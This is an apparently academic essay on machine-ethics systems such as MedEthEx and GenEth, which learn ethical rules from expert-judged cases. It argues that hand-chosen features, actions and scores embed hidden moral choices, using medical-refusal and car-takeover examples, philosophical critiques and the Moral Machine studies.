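# Hand-designed case features as hidden moral choices in systems that learn ethical principles

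## How these systems turn a case into numbers and the numbers into a rule

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make machines behave acceptably toward people by giving them some ethical component. In the simplest designs, a programmer writes the ethical rules. In a principle-induction system, experts instead judge a set of cases, and the program generalises from their verdicts to an explicit rule for new cases. The chief examples are MedEthEx and GenEth, the work of Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut.

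Suppose a patient refuses a dose of medicine, and a reminder device must either notify a doctor or leave the patient alone. The learning program receives this case only as a few whole numbers, which represent how far each action satisfies or violates duties such as preventing harm and respecting the patient's choices. Somebody has to pick the duties and assign the numbers before learning starts, and these choices look much like moral judgements.

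### Ross's duties and the procedure he left out

The practice of weighing several duties against each other comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971). His central idea is the *prima facie duty*, a duty that holds unless a stronger duty in the same situation overrides it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) describes this as the most innovative element of his theory. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) lists the seven duties Ross proposed: fidelity (keeping promises), reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (not doing harm) and self-improvement. Ross allowed that others might change the list.

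Ross wanted several duties because he thought utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences alone, oversimplified people's relations to one another. In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, he pointed out that a neighbour who could benefit from my actions may also be someone I made a promise to, my creditor, or my child, and that each of these relations creates its own duty.

Ross offered no formula for resolving conflicts between such duties. He wrote that one must study the situation until one forms "the considered opinion (it is never more)" that one duty is more binding than the others. According to Wikipedia's article on *The Right and the Good*, the book in which Ross set out the theory, he held that we can know the general duties as securely as the axioms of arithmetic, but that our absolute duty in a particular case is usually too complex for us to know in the strict sense.

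Anderson and colleagues wanted an ethical theory to be consistent, complete, practical to follow and in agreement with expert intuition. They argued that without a decision procedure, Ross's theory can fail on all four counts. If fidelity favours an act and beneficence opposes it, the theory makes the act both right and wrong and gives no single answer to follow. A person can also excuse almost anything by claiming that the duty behind it outweighed the others.

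The charge of inconsistency seems unfair to Ross. The teaching notes *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory* stress that he treated a prima facie duty as fundamentally different from a "duty proper". Two conflicting prima facie duties are therefore not two conflicting verdicts. The charge about excuses is harder to answer. It also matters most for a machine, since no programmer can code the instruction "form a considered opinion".

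Their remedy borrows from the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which goes back and forth between verdicts on particular cases and general principles. The researchers look for dilemmas in which duties conflict but ethicists still agree on the right action. A machine-learning program derives a rule from these cases, which the researchers then test on further cases and refine where it departs from the ethicists' intuitions. The method still relies on intuition, but Ross left it to each person at the moment of decision, whereas here experts exercise it in advance, on cases that someone has selected. Anderson and colleagues accept that the program can learn a rule only as far as the experts agree.

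### From Jeremy to GenEth

The Andersons' first program, Jeremy, used cruder arithmetic to implement Jeremy Bentham's version of utilitarianism. Their project site, Machine Ethics, dates it to 2004. A user estimated each affected person's pleasure or displeasure, on a scale from 2 down to -2, and its likelihood, as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplied the two figures, added up the products for everyone affected and recommended the action with the highest total. Anderson and colleagues abandoned the theory because it can permit violations of individual rights, such as killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Their later systems still used numbers, with a single figure for each duty that combined its intensity, its duration and how many people it affected.

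MedEthEx (2005–06) was the first of these systems. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) presented it as a step toward machines that could deal sensitively with people in need of health care. When a competent adult patient refuses a recommended treatment, it advises the health worker whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal. The duties it uses come from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard text by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, and it learned its rule from four training cases.

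The Andersons then applied that rule in EthEl, the medication reminder they presented in *ETHEL* (2008). The option to notify an overseer replaced the option to try again, and EthEl acted on the result itself, whereas MedEthEx had only given advice. In a 2010 *Scientific American* article, they described a robot that used this kind of principle to decide how often to remind a patient.

In *GENETH* (2013), Anderson and Anderson conceded that their earlier work had biased the learner by assuming particular duties and particular ranges of numbers for them. GenEth starts with neither. An ethicist enters cases in a dialogue with the program, and the duties and ranges accumulate as the cases require them. A fuller conference paper followed in 2014, and a journal version, *GenEth*, appeared in *Paladyn* in 2018. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, also from 2018, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz implemented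 the approach in a simulated and a physical robot.

### The five parts of a GenEth dilemma

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, set out a scheme with five parts, each of which builds on the one before.

- A *feature* is an ethically relevant aspect of an action, such as harm, benefit or respect for autonomy. GenEth stores it as a whole number, positive for the degree to which the feature is present in the action and negative for the degree to which it is absent.
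- Each feature yields a *duty*, either to maximize the feature or to minimize it. The duty's number, its *score*, is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if the action violates it. For a duty to maximize, the score equals the feature's number; for a duty to minimize, the sign flips.
- An *action* is the list of its scores.
- A *case* relates two actions. It is the list of *duty differences*: one action's score on each duty minus the other action's score on the same duty.
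- A *principle* is the learned rule, which takes those differences and returns "true" when the first action is ethically preferable to the second.

In a case from the 2013 paper, a doctor has prescribed a medicine that would bring a small benefit, and the patient does not respond at all when reminded. Each option is scored on four duties, in this order: harm, benefit, autonomy and interaction (whether the patient is responding to anyone). Notifying the overseer scores (0, 1, -1, 1) and not notifying scores (0, -1, 1, -1). Subtracting the second set from the first gives (0, 2, -2, 2). For this case, the learner receives only those four differences and the ethicist's verdict that notifying is right. Anderson and Anderson defend leaving out everything else on the grounds that, ethically, an action is nothing more than the degrees of its relevant features.

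The rule itself always has the same form. For actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ and duties $d_1$ to $d_n$, with $\Delta d_i$ standing for the difference on duty $i$,

$$p(a_1,a_2) \leftarrow (\Delta d_1 \ge v_{1,1} \wedge \dots \wedge \Delta d_n \ge v_{n,1}) \vee \dots \vee (\Delta d_1 \ge v_{1,m} \wedge \dots \wedge \Delta d_n \ge v_{n,m})$$

Each bracket is a *clause*, a set of lower bounds that the differences must all meet (∧ means "and"). The clauses are joined by ∨, which means "or", so meeting any one of them is enough to make $a_1$ preferable. A bound at the lowest possible value constrains nothing, so in practice it is left out of the written rule. In the case of the unresponsive patient, the deciding clause is just $\Delta$ interaction ≥ 1, which a difference of 2 meets.

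Anderson and colleagues favored clauses over giving each duty a weight and adding up the results, arguing that weights are not expressive enough. Two of the MedEthEx training cases are sufficient to show this. In one, the right action is ahead by 3 on autonomy and behind by 4 on both harm and benefit. In the other, the right action is behind by 2 on autonomy and ahead by 2 on both harm and benefit. If the weights for autonomy, harm and benefit are *a*, *h* and *b*, the first verdict requires 3*a* > 4(*h* + *b*), and the second requires *h* + *b* > *a*. Together they imply 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible unless *a* is negative. Separate clauses can accommodate both verdicts.

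The form of the rule itself has moral content, however. Because it sets only lower bounds, doing better on a duty can never count against an action. Anderson and colleagues regard this as common sense, and it seems fairly safe as long as the duties are the right ones. The reliance on differences is more debatable. On a scale from -1 to +1, the difference is 1 both when an action satisfies a duty that the other leaves untouched and when it leaves untouched a duty that the other violates. A bound on that duty therefore cannot reflect the view that violating a duty is worse than merely failing to advance it.

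### How the program finds the bounds

The learning method is *inductive logic programming* (ILP), a kind of machine learning that outputs a set of logical rules. The user supplies positive examples, for which the relation to be learned is true, and negative examples, for which it is false. The program looks for a rule that is complete, meaning it *covers* (returns "true" for) every positive example, and consistent, meaning it covers no negative one. GenEth generates its negative examples from the positive ones. If notifying is preferable to not notifying in some case, then not notifying is not preferable to notifying, so the program reverses the signs of the differences and uses the result as a negative example.

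Anderson and Anderson explain the search with a single duty *d*, which an action can satisfy (+1), violate (-1) or leave uninvolved (0). The difference between two actions' values therefore ranges from -2 to +2. In the training case, the right action satisfies the duty and the wrong one violates it, so the difference is 1 - (-1) = 2. The reversed case has a difference of -2.

The rule $\Delta d = 2$ would fit this evidence perfectly but be nearly useless. If one action in a new case satisfies the duty and the other doesn't involve it, the difference is 1, so the rule doesn't apply, even though the first action is clearly preferable. This is overfitting, a match to the training examples so exact that it does not carry over to others. To avoid it, GenEth starts with the most general rule possible, $\Delta d \ge -2$, which every case meets and which makes every action preferable to every other.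 It then raises the bound one step at a time.

A bound of -1 excludes the reversed case and keeps the training case, so it is enough for those two examples. But if two actions do equally well on the duty, their difference is 0, and the rule would still rank each above the other. Once ties also count as negative examples, the bound has to rise again, to 1, because a tie would still meet a bound of 0. The final rule, $\Delta d \ge 1$, makes an action preferable if it does better on the duty by at least one point.

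| Difference on the duty | Bound -2 | Bound -1 | Bound 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the training case) | covered | covered | covered |
| 1 (a new case) | covered | covered | covered |
| 0 (a tie) | covered | covered | not covered |
| -1 (the action does slightly worse) | covered | covered | not covered |
| -2 (the training case reversed) | covered | not covered | not covered |

In the row for -1, the rule prefers an action that does slightly worse on the only duty there is. GenEth's rule did this in the 2013 demonstration. After the first medication case, it favoured notifying whenever the difference on harm was at least -1, and the bound rose to 1 only after the next case. Anderson and Anderson call verdicts on untested cases provisional, which is apt given so few examples.

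With several duties, the search runs the same way, except that raising the bounds far enough to exclude the negative cases may also exclude some positive ones. When that happens, Anderson and Anderson's program adds a new clause with every bound at its minimum, then raises those bounds until the clause covers at least one of the leftover positive cases and no negative case. It repeats this until the clauses cover every positive case.

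### A readable rule and its unread inputs

These systems are attractive mainly because people can read the rules they learn. Anderson and colleagues put the MedEthEx rule into one sentence: a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it isn't fully autonomous and there is either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. A doctor can disagree with that rule, and a reviewer can find the clause behind a particular decision and trace it to the training cases that produced it.

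Other methods explain much less. The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a neural network to classify acts of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable. It gave plausible answers to new cases, but such a network supplies no argument for its answers. Anderson and Anderson similarly describe the explanatory power of support vector machines, a statistical classification technique, as "next to nil". They add that ILP suits a field in which agreed examples are scarce. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) also favours logic, arguing that humans easily understand logic rules and that justified trust in an autonomous system requires it to explain its decisions as well as behave ethically.

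The objection is that the rule is readable, but the judgements that produced its inputs may not be. A reviewer who sees that an action scored +1 on preventing harm can check whether 1 satisfies the rule's bound, but can't tell from the score alone why the person or program that assigned it thought harm was at stake.

GenEth's own medication cases show that classing the same fact as a benefit or a harm can change the rule's verdict. In one case, the medicine would make the patient a little more comfortable, the patient doesn't want it, and the ethicist's verdict is not to notify. The ethicist treated the comfort as a small benefit, with a difference of 2 in favour of notifying. The rule GenEth had learned after three cases requires a difference of at least 3 on benefit, so it gives the same verdict. But one could just as well say that the patient suffers discomfort without the medicine, and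 count that as a harm. The rule requires a difference of only 1 on harm, so a difference of 2 would make it favour notifying.

The Andersons partly address this problem. GenEth stores the features and scores of its training cases, and a user can inspect and edit them. If an ethicist had entered the discomfort as a harm, the case would have conflicted with an earlier one, and the program would have prompted the ethicist to resolve the conflict. This check relies on an expert verdict, so it doesn't cover cases that arise once the rule is in use, which have scores but no verdict. The Andersons also place part of the scoring outside the principle. They treat time and probability, which affect a feature's value, as "meta-features" and leave them to whatever other components of the system supply the current scores.

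## Choosing the dilemma, the possible actions and the duties

Before an ethicist can class a patient's discomfort as a harm or as a missed benefit, somebody has to decide what question the system will answer, which actions it will compare and which duties it will score them on. These set-up decisions settle quite a lot of the ethics before the first training case.

### Before MedEthEx's first case

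MedEthEx deals only with a competent adult's refusal of treatment, and it compares only two actions, trying again to change the patient's mind and accepting the refusal. Beauchamp and Childress's textbook lists four duties: beneficence, nonmaleficence, justice and respect for autonomy. Anderson and colleagues used all but justice, which they left for future work that they hoped would show how far bioethicists agree about it.

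The researchers chose this theory and this field for largely practical reasons. Four duties were more manageable than Ross's seven, one member of the team had a background in biomedical ethics, and health workers would probably have the information they needed to judge a case. The researchers also thought that biomedical ethicists agreed with each other more than ethicists in other applied fields did. These are sensible reasons for choosing a starting point, but they don't show that justice is irrelevant when a patient refuses treatment.

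With three duties, and differences from -4 to 4 on each, there are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 combinations. Only 18 of them can occur in this dilemma, because harm and benefit each have three levels (none, some, a great deal) and the patient's decision either is or isn't fully autonomous. Anderson and colleagues count it in favour of their approach that four training cases were enough to produce a rule covering the other 14. That is less surprising given that the choice of dilemma had already ruled out 711 of the 729 combinations.

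It also removed some things that matter. In the first training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, although the infection will probably kill him without it. The right answer is to accept his refusal, because the decision concerns his own body. If the infection were contagious, that reason would no longer quite hold, since his refusal would also endanger the people he lives with. But MedEthEx defines nonmaleficence in terms of harm to the patient, so the contagious case would have the same scores as the original, and the program would have to give the same advice.

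The short list of actions can also leave out the help a patient needs. Anderson and colleagues count a lack of funds as an external constraint that can make a decision less than fully autonomous. Suppose a patient turns down a life-saving drug because she can't afford it. Trying again scores 4 higher on preventing harm and only 2 lower on autonomy, which satisfies one of the rule's clauses, so MedEthEx advises the doctor to try to change her mind. She needs the money, but the program can't compare persuasion with finding her a cheaper drug or help with the bill. Because it has no duty of justice, it also can't record that she may have a claim to the treatment.

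Even the decision to use Ross-style duties is disputed. The Andersons prefer them to single-principle theories because they allow for "needed exceptions". Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do machines have prima facie duties?*, reply that this begs the question, presumably because rival theories disagree about which exceptions are needed. They defend a version of utilitarianism that requires good enough results instead of the best possible ones, and argue that it leads to the same conclusion as the Andersons' duties about when a care robot should override an elderly patient. If they are right, matching the experts on that case doesn't show that the designers picked the right considerations.

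### Five features and two actions for a car

GenEth starts with no duties, which moves these choices from the programmer to the ethicist who enters the cases. In the driving example from Anderson and Anderson's 2014 paper, a driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit an object, and the question is whether an automated system should take over. The two actions are to take control and not to take control. The ethicist lists five features, each with a duty to maximize it:

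- prevention of collision
- staying in lane
- respect for driver autonomy
- keeping within the speed limit
- prevention of imminent harm to persons

The table gives the six training cases. Each number is a duty difference, and a positive one counts in favour of taking control.

| Case | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | 0 | 0 | -2 | 0 | 0 | Leave the driver in control |
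| 2. Driver weaves in and out of lane, nothing ahead | 0 | 2 | -2 | 0 | 0 | Take control |
| 3. Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | 0 | 0 | -2 | 2 | -2 | Leave the driver in control |
| 4. Bale of hay ahead, another vehicle close behind | 1 | 0 | -2 | 0 | 4 | Take control |
| 5. Driver speeds greatly for no apparent reason | 0 | 0 | -2 | 4 | 0 | Take control |
| 6. Person ahead, driver has not begun to brake | 0 | 0 | -2 | 0 | 2 | Take control |

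In the autonomy column, taking control always scores -1 and leaving the driver alone always scores +1, so in these cases the feature only identifies the action. It doesn't distinguish a driver who has made a deliberate choice from one who has fallen asleep.

The actions are also coarse. "Take control" doesn't specify whether the car will brake, swerve or slow down gently, although this choice can greatly affect who gets hurt. There is no option to sound a warning, which in Case 5 might deal with the speeding without reducing the driver's autonomy.

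### What an omission asserts

Anderson and Anderson hold that if two cases have the same features to the same degree, an action can't be right in one while the comparable action is wrong in the other. For two cases $c$ and $c'$, the form of the rule guarantees this:

$$\Delta d_i(c) = \Delta d_i(c') \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,n \ \Rightarrow\ p(c) = p(c')$$

Few philosophers would object to the principle if the $n$ duties covered everything that matters morally. The program applies it to whatever duties are on the list, which makes it a much stronger claim. It then implies that a feature left off the list never changes which action is right once the listed differences are fixed.

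Omitting a duty has the same effect on verdicts as listing it and setting its bound to the minimum in every clause, so the system behaves as if it had learned that the duty is irrelevant. A new training case can raise the bound on a listed duty, but it can't by itself add an omitted one. In GenEth, an ethicist can add a feature, and the program suggests doing so when two cases clash. Because the written rule leaves out bounds set to the minimum, someone who reads only the rule can't tell whether a missing duty turned out not to matter or was never considered.

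In Cases 3 and 5, for example, both drivers are speeding, but the harm feature lets the system treat the trip to the hospital differently. Another driver might be speeding just as badly as the one in Case 5, but to see a dying parent. Arriving in time prevents no collision or other imminent harm, so the case has the same five numbers as Case 5 and the system takes the wheel. That may be right, but the verdict comes from the list of features, and no ethicist has judged the case.

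### Two features for one crash

Features can also overlap. Anderson and Anderson describe collisions as damage to vehicles, which should make "prevention of collision" distinct from "prevention of imminent harm to persons". But in Case 4 the ethicist counts the danger under both features. In Case 6, where the car is about to run somebody over, both possible actions score 0 on collision.

If the system added up weighted scores, counting the same crash twice would just make it weigh more. With clauses, the effect is less obvious. In Case 4, taking control is ahead on both duties, so a clause about either one could cover the case, and GenEth's search settled on collision. After the first four cases, the rule made an action preferable if it met any one of these conditions:

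- it is ahead by at least 1 on staying in lane
- it is ahead by at least 1 on preventing collision
- it is behind by no more than 1 on lane and on autonomy, and by no more than 3 on harm

Under this rule, being ahead on harm was not enough by itself. In Case 6, which comes later in the sequence, taking control is ahead by 2 on harm, but it is level on lane and collision and behind by 2 on autonomy, so it meets none of the conditions. Leaving the driver in control meets the last condition because it is ahead on autonomy and behind by only 2 on harm, so the rule would let the driver hit the pedestrian.

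If the ethicist had also scored running into a person as a collision, taking control would have met the second condition, and each action would have counted as preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson's full set of six cases fixes the error, since the final rule has a clause for harm alone. But the error depended on how the ethicist separated one feature from another, which the text of the rule doesn't show.

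### Arvan's objections to the driving list

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that these features and duties are much more controversial than the Andersons suppose. His simplest example is staying in lane. Arvan (2018), in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, points out that many people see nothing wrong with minor lawbreaking that harms nobody, and that drivers sometimes leave their lane for good reasons. He has done so himself several times to check his car for mechanical problems.

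He seems right about this one. On an empty road, his test has the same numbers as Case 2, so the system would take over. Presumably the ethicist wanted the car to take control from a weaving driver because weaving suggests a drunk or drowsy driver. If so, the duty that matters is to prevent harm, and lane position is only evidence of danger. Listing lane position as a duty gives it moral force even when there is no danger.

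Arvan also objects to the theory behind the list. Many Kantians would reject a duty to maximize the prevention of harm, since they deny that morality is a matter of consequences. He thinks the list assumes strict impartiality, with everybody's life and autonomy counting equally, whereas many ethicists and laypeople believe love and friendship can permit or even require partiality.

Arvan combines these points in a single case. Two families who are old friends are driving side by side on a freeway. The first family's car, which GenEth governs, brakes to avoid the vehicle in front. Behind it, a driver staring at a phone is about to cause a ten-car pile-up that could kill six people. The system calculates that it can prevent the pile-up by steering into the second family's car, which would kill three children. Arvan expects it would almost certainly do this. He thinks many people would be horrified,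 partly because the decision ignores the friendship and the distracted driver's negligence.

The published rule gives a stranger result for this case. In its final version, an action is preferable if it is ahead by at least 1 on any one of lane, collision or harm. Steering into the other car replaces a ten-car crash with a smaller one, so it should be ahead on collision, and perhaps on harm too. But it also means leaving the lane, which scores -1 in Case 1. Braking in lane should score at least 0, so leaving the driver in control is ahead by at least 1 on that duty. Each action therefore counts as preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson describe a rule that returns "true" for every pair of actions as making them all equally preferable, so the natural reading is a tie. Arvan's "almost certainly" is too strong, but the tie is a weak defence against the objection because it lets lane-keeping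 offset several deaths.

More training could fix that part. Anderson and Anderson admit that six cases don't cover everything an assisted-driving system would have to do, and one more case, in which people die because the car stays in its lane, would force the program to limit how much harm the lane clause allows. But more cases scored on the same five features, however many, could not make the program take the friendship or the negligence into account.

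Arvan doesn't think adding exceptions would solve the problem either, because there is no agreed list of them. Whether to include negligence, for example, is itself a moral decision. If the system could infer that distracted drivers have given up their right to protection, it might steer into them rather than others, even when they had nothing to do with the danger.

### Whether agreement among ethicists is enough

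Anderson and Anderson have a general answer to disputes like these. They maintain that ethicists agree on the relevant features and the right action in many cases, and that machines shouldn't make decisions where ethicists disagree. They add that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat each other.

This last point somewhat weakens the friendship objection. The friendship gives the first family a reason to protect the second, but it's not clear that the car has the same reason, since it isn't a friend of either family. Someone could reasonably want a car to have no information about who is friends with whom. Leaving out a feature can be a considered moral choice, and in this case it may be the right one.

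The rest of the answer is weaker, because people can agree that autonomy and harm matter in Case 3 without accepting the list's implication that nothing outside it matters in any case. The contagious patient shows how a set of duties can fit the cases that suggested it but fail on a similar one.

Keeping machines out of contested cases also requires a way to recognise them. GenEth's rule would receive the pile-up as five numbers, with no sign that ethicists would argue about it. If the list leaves out the considerations they disagree about, the rule can't distinguish the case from an uncontested one. In the driving dilemma, standing aside is itself one of the two actions, so a machine that stays out of contested cases leaves the driver in control.

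Anderson and Anderson say that GenEth can show whether ethicists disagree about the features, their degrees or their relative weights. This is an advantage over a list of verdicts alone, but it only helps with cases that somebody has thought to enter.

### Relevant descriptions and moral salience

Moral philosophers encountered this problem long before anyone built such a program. Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on maxims, or personal principles of action, that they could will as laws for everyone. In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1958) objected that this test is useless until someone stipulates what counts as a relevant description of the act. She thought Kant was so strict about lying that it never occurred to him to describe a lie as anything but a lie. The result of the test may well be different for the maxim "lie in order to save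 someone from a murderer" than for "lie".

Anscombe made the same complaint about John Stuart Mill. He thought we should follow a principle based on utility when an act falls under only one, and calculate the consequences only when it falls under none or under several that conflict. She replied that almost any act that falls under one such principle can fall under several if it is described differently.

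A feature list is the kind of stipulation Anscombe demanded. Whoever writes "prevention of collision, staying in lane, respect for driver autonomy" specifies which descriptions of a driver's behaviour are relevant. GenEth is more explicit here than Kant or Mill, so a critic like Arvan has something definite to dispute.

Another part of her paper suggests that no such list could be complete. If I order potatoes and the grocer delivers them, I normally owe him money. But Anscombe argued that no theory can provide for every exceptional circumstance, because one can always imagine a further context that changes the meaning of the last. Similarly, leaving the lane is harmless on an empty road, but dangerous if the driver is asleep, and sensible if the driver is deliberately testing the steering. A designer can still list the circumstances a device is likely to meet, but someone has to judge when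 the list is good enough.

The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman (1985) partly defended Kant in *The Practice of Moral Judgment*. She argued that people have already picked out the parts of a situation that call for moral attention before they apply Kant's test, so their description of what they are about to do isn't neutral. They pick these out using what she called rules of moral salience, which they acquire through their moral upbringing. These rules let a person see that there is a moral question but don't settle what to do. A principle can answer the question only after the person has seen it.

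On Herman's account, then, noticing comes before applying a principle. In a principle-induction system, the ethicist does most of the noticing while choosing the features, before learning starts, and the learned rule covers only the application. A driver might realise halfway through a manoeuvre that the person in the road is a child who hasn't seen the car. That fact can't affect the result of GenEth's rule unless somebody has decided how it changes one of the five scores.

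### The missing option in the Moral Machine

Fixed options shape people's answers too. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website where millions of people chose whom an autonomous car should save when it couldn't save everyone. In 2018, the researchers who ran it reported that participants preferred to save women over men, the young over the old, and people of high status over those of low status.

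The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray suspected that the format had produced some of these preferences. If the only choices are to kill men or to kill women, a person who thinks gender should make no difference cannot say so directly. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), they randomly divided 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups. The 1,129 people in one group had to choose whom the car should save, and 87.7% chose women over men. The 1,223 in the other group could also choose to treat both equally, and 97.9% did.

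These results are compatible because people with almost no preference between two options must still pick one when the choice is forced, and a large majority can pick the same one. GenEth's cases similarly require the ethicist to name one action as preferable. However, Bigman and Gray's participants were members of the public answering questions about policy, so their results only suggest what might happen with ethicists.

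People may have liked the third option because it was the only one that didn't mention killing. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded that option to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The exception was obedience to the law, where 53.1% wanted to spare the law-abiding. In a third study, 993 Americans chose between a car that considered only the structure of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, and one that also considered personal features. Of these participants, 89.9% chose the first car.

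The Moral Machine researchers weren't fully persuaded. In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a car that treats children and elderly people equally could just as accurately be said to "indiscriminately kill" both. This is Anscombe's problem in a questionnaire, since two accurate descriptions of the same policy would probably get different levels of support. The researchers also noted that the new wording in Bigman and Gray's second study had cut support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

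They also had unpublished data of their own. After making their choices, some Moral Machine users had seen sliders on which they could say how much each factor should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among the 585,531 who moved at least one slider, equal treatment was the most common answer on gender, fitness and status, although the same users' choices had favoured people of high status. On the sliders, they still clearly preferred to save more lives, younger people and pedestrians crossing legally.

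Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have carried over some of the effect of the forced format. Awad and colleagues partly dealt with this by looking separately at the users who had moved each slider, and found much the same pattern.

So on gender, fitness and status, both the questionnaire and the sliders suggest that most people want a car to ignore the feature. This also supports impartiality against Arvan, at least for these features. On age, however, about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally, while the slider users clearly leaned towards saving the young. A designer deciding whether to include age in a car's list of features would therefore get different answers from the two methods.

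## Scoring how far an action satisfies or violates a duty

After the designers have settled the dilemma, the actions and the duties, someone still has to give each action a numerical score for each duty. MedEthEx is a good example because Anderson and colleagues defined what every score means, and the 18 possible cases are few enough to check one by one.

### What the MedEthEx scores mean

| Score | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
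|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | Will probably cause the patient severe harm that was preventable | The other action would probably have improved the patient's quality of life a lot | Not used |
| -1 | Will probably cause some preventable harm | The other action would probably have improved it somewhat | Tries again to change the patient's mind |
| 0 | Will probably neither cause nor prevent harm | Neither action is likely to improve it | Not used |
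| +1 | Will probably prevent some harm | Will probably improve it somewhat | Follows the patient's wishes, but the health worker believes the decision isn't fully autonomous |
| +2 | Will probably prevent severe harm | Will probably improve it a lot | Follows the patient's wishes, and the health worker believes the decision is fully autonomous |

The nonmaleficence scale reflects a position on a disputed question. Ross's duty was not to do harm, and many people think it is worse to injure someone than to let an injury happen. In MedEthEx, a doctor who accepts a patient's refusal of treatment "causes" the harm that treatment would have prevented, so accepting the refusal can score as badly as injuring the patient.

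An action's negative score for beneficence depends on what the other action would have achieved. If trying again scores +2, accepting must score -2, so one large improvement in the patient's life produces a difference of 4 between the two actions.

Autonomy uses only three of the five scores. Anderson and colleagues leave out 0 because the dilemma always involves autonomy, and -2 because nobody ever forces treatment on the patient. Trying again always scores -1. The scorer therefore has one thing to decide, which is whether accepting the refusal scores +1 or +2, and the answer depends on what the health worker believes about the patient's decision. To count as fully autonomous, the decision must meet three criteria, for which Anderson and colleagues cite a textbook by Mappes and DeGrazia:

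- The patient understands the medical situation, and what will probably happen without treatment, well enough.
- The decision is sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from other people or a lack of money.
- It is sufficiently free of internal constraints, such as pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears, or values that will probably change.

All three are matters of degree, and the paper doesn't specify how much understanding or freedom is enough. The scorer has to turn them into a yes or a no.

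### Four cases and the rule they produced

Anderson and colleagues based the verdicts on the intuitions of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote *Deciding for Others*, and of "our project's ethicist", presumably Susan Leigh Anderson, the only philosopher on the team of three. They add that this ethicist's views reflect a general consensus. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, quote a 2011 chapter in which the Andersons explain that ethicists' intuitions supplied both the preferable action and the scores for how far each action satisfied or violated a duty.

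The first training case is the religious patient who refuses an antibiotic. In the second, a patient refuses a medicine after hearing false rumours that it is unsafe. The medicine could only relieve some symptoms of a virus. In the third, a man with incurable cancer has convinced himself that he is healthy and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. In the fourth, a man refuses simple surgery for a large noncancerous growth on his face, which has damaged his career and social life. He refuses because he is resigned to being an outcast, and his doctor thinks this resignation comes from depression.

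The table lists scores in the order harm, benefit, autonomy, where "harm" means the duty to avoid harm. The last column gives the right action's scores minus the wrong action's.

| Case | Try again | Accept | Right action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic, religious refusal | (2, 2, -1) | (-2, -2, 2) | Accept | (-4, -4, 3) |
| 2. Symptom relief, false rumours | (0, 1, -1) | (0, -1, 1) | Accept | (0, -2, 2) |
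| 3. Chemotherapy, denial | (1, 1, -1) | (-1, -1, 1) | Try again | (2, 2, -2) |
| 4. Facial surgery, depression | (0, 2, -1) | (0, -2, 1) | Try again | (0, 4, -2) |

From these cases, MedEthEx learned four clauses, any one of which is enough to make an action preferable:

1. $\Delta\text{autonomy} \ge 3$
2. $\Delta\text{harm} \ge -1 \,\wedge\, \Delta\text{benefit} \ge -3 \,\wedge\, \Delta\text{autonomy} \ge -1$
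3. $\Delta\text{harm} \ge 1 \,\wedge\, \Delta\text{autonomy} \ge -2$
4. $\Delta\text{benefit} \ge 3 \,\wedge\, \Delta\text{autonomy} \ge -2$

The first clause needs a bound of 3 because accepting is the wrong action in Cases 3 and 4, even though it scores 2 higher on autonomy. A bound of 2 would have covered these two negative examples.

### One point of autonomy

Suppose the scorer believes the religious patient's decision is fully autonomous. Accepting it then scores +2 on autonomy, and its differences over trying again are (-4, -4, 3), so the first clause makes accepting preferable. Trying again meets no clause, because it is behind by 3 on autonomy and the other clauses allow a deficit of at most 2. The doctor should therefore let the patient refuse.

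Suppose a second scorer agrees about the infection, the drug and the risk of death, but doubts that the decision is fully autonomous. Accepting the decision then scores +1 for autonomy, and its differences are (-4, -4, 2), which meet none of the clauses. The differences for trying again are (4, 4, -2), which meet the third and fourth clauses, so the doctor should try to change the patient's mind.

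The next table gives the advice for all 18 cases, calculated from the published clauses. Anderson and colleagues do not publish such a table, but this one agrees with their count of how many untrained cases each clause covers. The numbers in brackets show which clauses each action meets.

| Harm from refusing | Benefit lost by refusing | Accepting scores +2 on autonomy | Accepting scores +1 on autonomy |
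|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Accept (1, 2) | Accept (2) |
| None | Some | Accept (1, 2) | Accept (2), training case 2 |
| None | Great | Accept (1) | **Try again** (4), training case 4 |
| Some | None | Accept (1) | **Try again** (3) |
| Some | Some | Accept (1) | **Try again** (3), training case 3 |
| Some | Great | Accept (1) | **Try again** (3, 4) |
| Severe | None | Accept (1) | **Try again** (3) |
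| Severe | Some | Accept (1) | **Try again** (3) |
| Severe | Great | Accept (1), training case 1 | **Try again** (3, 4) |

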